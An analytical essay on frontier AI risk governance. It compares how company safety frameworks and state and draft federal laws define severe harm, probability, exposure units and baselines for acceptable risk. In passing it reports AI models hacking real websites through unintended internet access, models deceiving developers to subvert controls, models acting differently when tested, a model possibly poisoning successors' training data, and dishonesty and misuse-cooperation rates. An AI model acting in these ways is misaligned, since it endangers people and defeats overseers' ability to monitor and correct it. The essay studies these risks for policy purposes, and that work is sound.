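OpenAI next considers the residual risk, including the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

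| Part of a threshold | What the framework specifies | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Whether larger disasters need stricter limits |
| Probability | OpenAI estimates it for three of the four kinds of danger | The highest probability it would accept |
| Exposure unit | The individual model | How risks add up across models |
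| Baseline | The tools available in 2021, for help to novices with biological or chemical threats | The baseline for most other tiers |
| Standard of proof | OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out | How much doubt is enough, and the size of the safety margin |

OpenAI's framework describes what a model in each tier can do, in some cases quite concretely. For example, the highest tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The largest gap is that the framework does not specify which safeguards would make such a model acceptable, or whether any could. An outsider with all of OpenAI's test results might agree with OpenAI about a model's tier and still be unable to predict whether OpenAI would release it.

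OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four main risks under the code. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may well be right, but its approach fits poorly with a code built around measurable tiers. The regulator, the AI Office, can at least expect to see more than the public does, because signatories give it a report on each model's risks.

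### Whether the rules should set a level

The case for regulating the process without setting an acceptable level of risk rests largely on how unsettled the science is. Some experts at the Paris summit had already pointed to the lack of accident data, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty behind false precision. A number in a standard could soon be out of date as well, because ISO reviews its standards every five years, while companies release new frontier models every few months.

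Differences between uses are another reason. The draft European standard covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it is hard to find one figure that suits both a biased hiring system and a faulty medical device. This argument is much weaker for frontier models. They have many uses, but only a few companies make the most capable ones, and those companies mostly worry about the same few catastrophes.

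Companies can define their risk tiers, test their models, allow a margin and document their reasons, and still accept very different risks. Suppose two companies that have done all this each have a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. One releases its model when the safeguards let through 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the other when they let through 1 in 20. If the two models receive the same requests, the second gives dangerous help fifty times as often. Both companies may have kept their promises under SB 53. Under the EU code, the Commission could reject the second company's justification, but it would have no published level of acceptable risk to judge it against.

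Ziosi and colleagues argue that uneven use of thresholds makes it hard for regulators and users to understand the risks that companies are taking. They contrast this with American aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In their 2025 comparison, they recommend that future standards tie each threshold to a severity and a likelihood, consistently enough for people to compare the tiers. This stops short of a common limit, so the two companies in the example could keep their different limits, but they would have to state them in terms that made the difference visible.

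## How much harm counts as severe

To state their limits in comparable terms, companies would first have to specify the size of the harm. Several companies and two US states have defined "severe" or "catastrophic" harm, but none of their definitions includes a probability. The minimum harm that qualifies ranges from about 50 casualties to a threat to human survival.

### From thousands of deaths to fifty

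The early company definitions described very large disasters. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of catastrophe (quoted in Kasirzadeh, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, 2024). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same figures for "severe harm" but also counts grave injuries. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

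Other definitions from 2025 start much lower. In February, the *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) kept those figures in August. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. California's SB 53, enacted in September and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set it at more than 50 people.

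California's figures spread quickly. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quoted the SB 53 definition in place of the company's own. New York adopted the definition almost word for word in the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. OpenAI used similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework. In October 2026, the figures appeared again in a confidential draft federal bill, which Politico obtained and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarised. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft represented the company's proposals.

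Neither xAI nor Anthropic now gives a general figure for severe harm in its main policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June, mentions "severity thresholds" but gives no number of deaths or dollars. xAI's 2025 figure helped decide which user requests called for heightened safeguards. For weapons of mass destruction, those safeguards now depend on whether a user's prompts show intent to develop, use or spread the weapons.

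Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. It gives a point of comparison for one danger, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

| Document | Date | Term | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | "Severe harm" | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
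| New York State Senate, first RAISE text | 2025 | "Critical harm" | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | "at least one billion dollars of damages to rights in money or property" |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | "Catastrophic malicious use events" | "more than one hundred deaths" | "over $1 billion in damages" |
| SB 53, from AGORA | September 2025 | "Catastrophic risk" | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | Over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" |
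| New York State Senate, final RAISE text | March 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | "Systemic risk" | "greater than 50 fatalities" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework | June 2026 | "Severe or systemic harm" | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No figure |
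| Draft federal bill, as TechSpot reported it | October 2026 | Not reported | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework are both in force, but their thresholds for severe harm differ. If "thousands" of casualties in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its casualty threshold is 40 times as high as the Frontier Governance Framework's and its financial threshold is 200 times as high. An attack that killed 500 people would be severe only under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

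Yet the two frameworks describe dangerous biological capabilities in nearly identical words. In both, a model reaches one level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and the next when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Perhaps these descriptions suit both sizes of disaster, since a known pathogen could kill 50 people or 5,000. But if OpenAI can lower its definition of severe harm so far without moving the capability threshold, the definition probably had little influence on where the threshold was set.

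### What the wording includes

Whether a definition counts injuries can matter more than whether its threshold is 50 or 100. A chemical attack that kills 8 people and seriously injures 300 qualifies under SB 53 and both New York texts, but xAI's 2025 figure covers only deaths. Summaries often omit this detail. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the full definition but shortens it in the opening synopsis to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". OpenAI's governance framework also mentions only fatalities, but this probably makes little difference because the framework elsewhere includes every catastrophic risk as California defines it.

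SB 53 counts the harm from a single incident and doesn't add up harm over a year. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, for a total of $2 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so whether the losses pass the limit depends on whether a court treats the thefts as one incident or 1,000. The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if the harm is immediate, or inevitable once the outcome has occurred, so damage that builds up slowly could fall outside the framework. Kasirzadeh points out that definitions covering one model at a time also miss harm that several models cause together.

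The financial limits cover different losses. OpenAI's "economic damage" would naturally include the income a factory loses while its computers are down. SB 53 covers only property, but this may be "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data could well count. It is less clear whether lost income would. A fall in share prices doesn't count, because legislators excluded it while narrowing the bill to answer its opponents. Without that exclusion, a modest security breach at a very large company could have passed $1 billion through the fall in its share price alone.

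The definitions also differ on how closely a model must be connected to the harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only devastation that a model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh objected that this left out indirect causes, such as an arms race that AI sets off between countries. Under SB 53, the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase the law does not define.

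Suppose a terrorist group with a trained chemist uses a model to solve one difficult production step and finishes its weapon a year early. The group would have succeeded eventually, so the attack might not have met Anthropic's old test. It could meet California's test if the model gave expert-level help. The developer would have a defence if the same information was publicly available in a similar form, but not if the only other source was a rival's general-purpose AI model.

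The first RAISE text was more explicit about attacks by people. A developer was responsible only if its activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. New York dropped this test when it adopted California's wording.

### A $20 billion cyberattack

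A hypothetical attack shows how much these details matter. Malicious software shuts down payment and delivery systems at thousands of companies for a week. Nobody is hurt or killed, but the companies lose $19.2 billion in business and spend $0.8 billion replacing wiped computers and data. In one version, criminals direct a frontier model throughout the attack. In the other, an AI agent carries it out with no meaningful human oversight.

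| Definition | Criminals direct the model | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No, at most a tenth of the required damage | No, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Probably not | Probably not |
| xAI, August 2025 | Only if it is a "cyberterrorist" attack on critical infrastructure | Same condition |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | No | Only if enough of the lost business counts as property |
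| First RAISE text | No | Possibly, since "rights in money" may cover more of the loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Probably | Probably |
| Draft federal bill, as TechSpot reported it | Yes, unless it copies California's oversight condition | Yes, if "damage" includes lost business |

California's dollar figure is irrelevant to the criminals' attack. SB 53 covers a catastrophe only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack directed by humans meets none of these conditions, so it would fall outside the definition even if it caused $500 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework is broader because it also implements the EU's code of practice. It lists large-scale cyberattacks as a risk without requiring the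 model to act alone.

When the agent acts alone, whether the attack qualifies under SB 53 depends on a small part of its total cost. If the wiped computers and data had cost $1.2 billion instead of $0.8 billion, the attack would very likely have qualified without anyone needing to argue that lost business counts.

### Why 50 people and $1 billion

Kasirzadeh's main criticism of such figures is that nobody has rigorously justified why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars and not hundreds of millions. A developer could argue for a higher number just to place its model in a lower risk category and avoid stricter rules. Kasirzadeh also asks who has the authority to put a value on human life, and proposes international working groups to justify the figures and decide how often to review them.

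The definitions imply a dollar value per casualty. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as equally serious, which implies $20 million per person. New York's first version implied $10 million, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework implies about $100 million at the low end of its ranges. All three give a serious or grave injury the same weight as a death.

Kasirzadeh's criticism of Anthropic's 2023 policy also applies to the later laws. SB 53 opens with a long list of findings about innovation, transparency and danger, but none of them explains the choice of a 50-person threshold. From 2027, a state department must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". New York, OpenAI and the draft federal bill also use California's figures, but this adds no independent support for them because the later documents largely followed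 California's.

Still, any numerical limit will look arbitrary at its edge. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem under the draft bill. A shared figure is also useful even if nobody can derive it, because two companies that use it are at least assessing disasters of the same size. How much justification the figure needs depends on what happens when a model crosses it.

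### Reporting harm and stopping a model

The level of harm that triggers a report can reasonably differ from the level that blocks a model, because mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary report takes up some of a company's and an official's time, while an unnecessary ban can deprive people of a useful model for months. It therefore makes sense to require reports of fairly small harms, partly to learn from them before a larger one happens, and to set a higher threshold for blocking a model.

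SB 53 has reporting triggers far below 50 casualties. Developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them outside a test to subvert their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. California normally allows 15 days for a report, and New York's final act allows 72 hours. The 50-casualty threshold mainly determines which possible disasters a company's safety framework must address.

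The first version of New York's act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final act has no such ban and requires only disclosure and reporting. New York lowered its figure from 100 people when it dropped the ban. A higher threshold for the ban would fit the greater burden it placed on developers, but New York more likely changed the figure to match California's.

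The draft federal bill would use California's figures as a condition for stopping a model. According to TechSpot, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models, and would report a danger of this size within 72 hours of finishing. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. This procedure offers some protection against unnecessary bans, a safeguard that a simple reporting duty doesn't need.

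Anthropic's bill would thus let a court block a model over harm far smaller than anything the company's own policy calls catastrophic. The two positions are compatible, since the policy concentrates the company's effort on the worst dangers and the bill defines when the government may intervene. But the bill's figure would also limit the government's power. According to TechSpot, no other federal department, agency or office could suspend a model, so no federal body could suspend one that seemed likely to kill 40 people, injure nobody else and do little damage.

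## The probability that is left unstated

The definitions of severe harm give a number for the size of a disaster but tend to give only an adjective for its likelihood. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties. xAI's framework of August 2025 focused on a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths. Neither text gives a number for "material" or "non-trivial". One company could take "non-trivial" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and both could be following the text, though the first would tolerate ten thousand times as much risk.

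### Twelve frameworks without a probability

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has looked systematically for the unstated probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They marked each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

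Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Most companies earned some credit for describing the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta did this best, naming catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. But none of the twelve gave a probability for harm of a given severity. OpenAI scored highest on this criterion, with 10%, for putting figures on severe harm without giving its probability. Almost no company described asking outsiders for guidance on how much risk to accept.

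The missing probability matters most when a company has to decide whether to stop. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI might temporarily shut down a system if running it would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". An employee who wanted to invoke this rule would have had to convince others that the increase was both material and unjustifiable, with no stated probability to compare it to.

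The scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would do badly. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment, and others. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessors' finding that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards also seems to conflict with xAI's document, which had a numerical limit on how many dangerous questions a model may answer.

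The finding about probability is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check it by searching the twelve documents for a number. The bigger problem is that some of the documents are out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and xAI has replaced its framework twice since August 2025.

### The documents of 2026

The newer frameworks mention probability more often but still don't set a limit on it. Like OpenAI, xAI has promised since June 2026 to estimate the probability of harm. xAI says it will do this for every systemic risk and then apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. Neither company gives the probability at which it would hold a model back.

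OpenAI and xAI use the same sentence, word for word, to say that their consideration of residual risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm". METR's sample framework for the EU code contains a similar phrase, so perhaps the wording spread among people drafting for the same rules. Readers have no way to tell from it whether the two companies accept the same risk.

One explanation for the missing limit is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. xAI notes that it is difficult to predict the probability of particular ways of losing control of a model. Even with this difficulty, a company could set a limit, just as a patient can decide to refuse any operation with more than a 1 in 100 chance of death before learning the odds for a particular one. The better objection to a numerical limit is that, in practice, a company can always produce an estimate below it if no one can measure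 the risk.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that people seeking chemical or biological weapons will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy has no footnote quantifying that phrase, though it has one for a capability threshold that depends on AI doubling the rate of AI progress. That footnote explains that if progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the rate means about an 81-fold increase.

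Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and expects to issue one every three to six months. These come closest to stating a probability, but they describe the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of a model's autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 gives nearly the same rating. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

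The August report also breaks the risk down in a way that looks ready for numbers. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. It separates misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds, one that affects a model's behaviour broadly and one that appears only in particular contexts. It then treats each kind as a product:

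expected harm = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic describes the formula's terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied. Suppose the probability and the unprevented share are both "low". A reader who takes "low" to mean 1% multiplies the harm by 1/10,000, while a reader who takes it to mean 10% multiplies it by 1/100, so their results differ by a factor of 100.

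Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as its argument requires. He points out that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only in a later review. He thinks "low" is a better rating than "very low" because the uncertainty alone rules out a more confident rating.

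Outsiders can dispute a rating like "very low", but it is hard to tell how large the disagreement is. Anthropic's February report gave that rating to the catastrophic risk from automated research and development, and METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support it. If Anthropic had written "1 in 10,000", METR could have replied that the evidence supported only 1 in 500, or no figure at all.

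It is also unclear what rating would stop a release. Under its policy, Anthropic must explain in each report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company might therefore accept a "moderate" risk from a very useful model but reject a "low" risk from a model with little benefit.

### What readers take probability words to mean

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when American estimators wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recounted in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65-35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind,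 and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20 in favour.

This was an informal poll of a small board, but the people who disagreed had written the sentence themselves. Kent proposed fixed meanings for expressions of probability, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points, and 93% for "almost certain", give or take about 6. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted.

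Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a later, more controlled exercise. Researchers gave 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports a set of sentences that differed only in their probability words, and asked for a percentage for each. The officers largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried Kent's remedy. Its reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret these terms as defined. They showed 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked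 what probabilities they conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. They typically put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even when they had the table. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the range beside the word brought the answers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern throughout.

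These results probably carry over to ratings such as "very low" and "unlikely", which also describe probability. If anything, AI companies' readers are worse off, because the companies publish no table of definitions. The probabilities involved are also much smaller than those the studies mostly tested, and everyday language has few words to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. If an author writes "very low" to mean 1 in 100,000 and a reader takes it to mean 5%, the reader's estimate is 5,000 times too high.

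Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people interpreted the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome was more severe. A "low" chance of catastrophe may therefore sound larger to readers than a "low" chance of a software fault, even if the writer meant the same number by both.

The experiments apply less well to "acceptable". Kent could ask his colleagues what odds they meant by "serious possibility", and they could have agreed on a number without deciding what to do about it, because the phrase was meant to describe how likely an event was. "Acceptable" also expresses a judgement about what harm is worth risking, and for what benefit. A table of definitions could fix the meaning of "low", but to define "acceptable" a company would have to decide how much risk to take.

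### One limit and three totals

Even a numerical risk limit is incomplete without an exposure unit, such as one model release or one company's releases over a year. If twelve companies each release five models a year, and all agree to accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the total risk depends on which unit the limit covers.

| What the limit covers | Limits in force each year | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
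|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 60 | 5.8% | 45% |
| Each company, for a year | 12 | 1.2% | 11% |
| The whole industry, for a year | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |

The table assumes that everyone runs exactly at the limit and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the limit and n is the number of times it applies. To keep the industry's total risk within 1 in 1,000 a year, each of the sixty models could contribute only about 1 in 60,000.

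The risks are unlikely to be independent, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Failures would then be more likely to happen together, which lowers the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe in a given year. But the expected number of catastrophes is still 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06 a year if each model's failure counts separately.

A limit per model also requires a rule about what counts as one model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that can work alone or as a team of agents, and its test results differ between the two modes. Anthropic's August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which, according to Axios, the company does not plan to release. A limit on *released* models would not cover it, even though several of the dangers in the report, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, would arise inside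 the company. How long a model stays in use also matters, because attackers have far more time with a model used for five years than with one withdrawn after three months.

Other industries often measure risk per year, so comparisons with them need a yearly figure. *Responsible Scaling*, a report by the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's early thresholds with a range of 0.01% to 0.00000001% a year and judged that the thresholds probably exceeded even the top of that range.

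The industry's total risk matters most to society. Anthropic recognises in its current policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and its aim of "reliably low" risk applies to the whole industry. No agreement divides that total among the companies, so each can regard its own share as small.

### xAI's two numbers

From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI published numbers that it called risk acceptance criteria. These were rates per test question, a much smaller unit than a model or a year. xAI would accept the risk of deploying a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The system also needed a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. xAI kept both criteria in its December 2025 version.

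MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score.

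Neither number is a probability of harm. To estimate that probability from the rate for restricted questions, xAI would need to know how many people seek dangerous help, how useful the answers are, and how many of those people could do the rest of the work. It would also have to account for repeated attempts. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model could get the same test score if its refusals fail only for a particular phrasing, but then a person who knows that phrasing gets an answer every time and everyone else gets none.

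The dishonesty criterion is even further from the danger it was meant to limit, loss of control. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies about mammoths because its instructions favour a sale is doing what its operator seems to want. A model with dangerous aims of its own might answer every question truthfully, especially if it could tell it was being tested. xAI acknowledged in its framework that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

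Results from Grok 4.20 support the objection. xAI had chosen the MASK score as its limit, and it reported in April 2026 that the model lied on 27% of questions in a modified version of the test, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI suggested that better instruction-following might explain the improvement, but better instruction-following also made the model more vulnerable to operators' instructions that encourage misuse. In tests with such instructions, it cooperated with misuse 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

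The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI credit for having quantitative thresholds but noted that the framework did not specify how a breach would lead to safeguards. xAI had already breached its dishonesty criterion about a week after first publishing it, when it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the card that the score did not raise serious concerns because the model was for programming and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. That may have been a reasonable view of the risk, but the criterion had no exception for programming models. When AI Lab Watch republished its criticism a week after the original post, xAI had not replied to it.

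xAI's numbers still have some value, because outsiders could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that the company had missed its own limit. But the numbers allowed only a partial check. The Grok 4.20 card mentions neither limit, and it gives no MASK result for the team-of-agents mode because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. On restricted chemistry and biology, xAI reports that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests", from which a reader can't tell whether the answer rate is below 1 in 20.

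xAI's framework of June 2026 contains neither criterion and does not explain their removal. The probability of harm, which the company now promises to estimate, would be a better quantity to limit than a score on MASK. If xAI released another model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, the release would not breach any figure in its framework.

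## Absolute risk, marginal risk and what competitors do

Two companies can accept the same probability of the same harm and still make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models, because they measure the added risk from different starting points.

Suppose two companies agree that a new model must not add more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that this chance would be 1% in a world without generative AI and is 1.8% with the models already on the market.

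| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | Yearly chance with the new model | Increase | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points | No |
| The tools of 2023 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.9 points | No |
| The best model already public | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | Yes |
| A rival's expected release of a similar model with weak safeguards | 2.2% | 2.2% | About zero | Yes |

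A company using either of the first two baselines would hold the model back, while one using either of the others would release it. In the first three rows, the public ends up with the same 2% chance of an attack. The no-AI baseline comes closest to absolute risk because it includes all the risk that AI has added. The last two baselines measure marginal risk.

Safety frameworks mix these baselines. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI to define how much help with a weapon makes a model dangerous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* tracks only catastrophic outcomes that people could not bring about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with what the tools available in 2021 could provide, and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 used the online resources available in 2023 as its baseline. Anthropic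 explained that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. A baseline that moved up with every release would hide most of that risk. Anthropic also admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice, presumably in part because testers can no longer use the internet of 2023.

Companies mostly use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. They tend to take competitors into account only later, when they decide how strong those safeguards must be.

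### How a rival's model can change the decision

Google routinely considers rivals' models when it assesses risk. In deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other public models can do. If another company's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

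Google treats security against theft similarly. It recommends a level of protection for each level of capability, but it may accept less protection if that matches or exceeds what other companies give similar models. It believes its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

OpenAI makes a more guarded exception in its Preparedness Framework. The company may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

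The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99.9% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in that risk. The internal group that reviews each release also routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that step, so a rival's conduct could influence a decision without any public announcement.

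Meta has moved away from this kind of comparison. The thresholds in the earlier version of its *Frontier AI Framework* depended on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If two companies each have a model that could guide the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it, so both could fall below the threshold even though the world would be safer without either. Meta may have meant that frontier AI as a whole had to be indispensable, a comparison with older tools, but the wording allows both readings.

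Meta announced the current version in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. A model now reaches the "high" threshold if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Several companies' models can meet that test at once. One part of the definition of "critical" risk still uses the word "uniquely", for releases whose danger Meta can't reduce. Meta also still evaluates comparable models from its own and other companies' work to anticipate risks and put its test results in context.

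### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic changed in the opposite direction, and much more visibly. Until February 2026 it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the policy, if a model needed the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it would first use interim measures such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these stronger steps.

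The promise was absolute in form, but a footnote contained an exception. Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the policy's second version, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would add only a little to the existing risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

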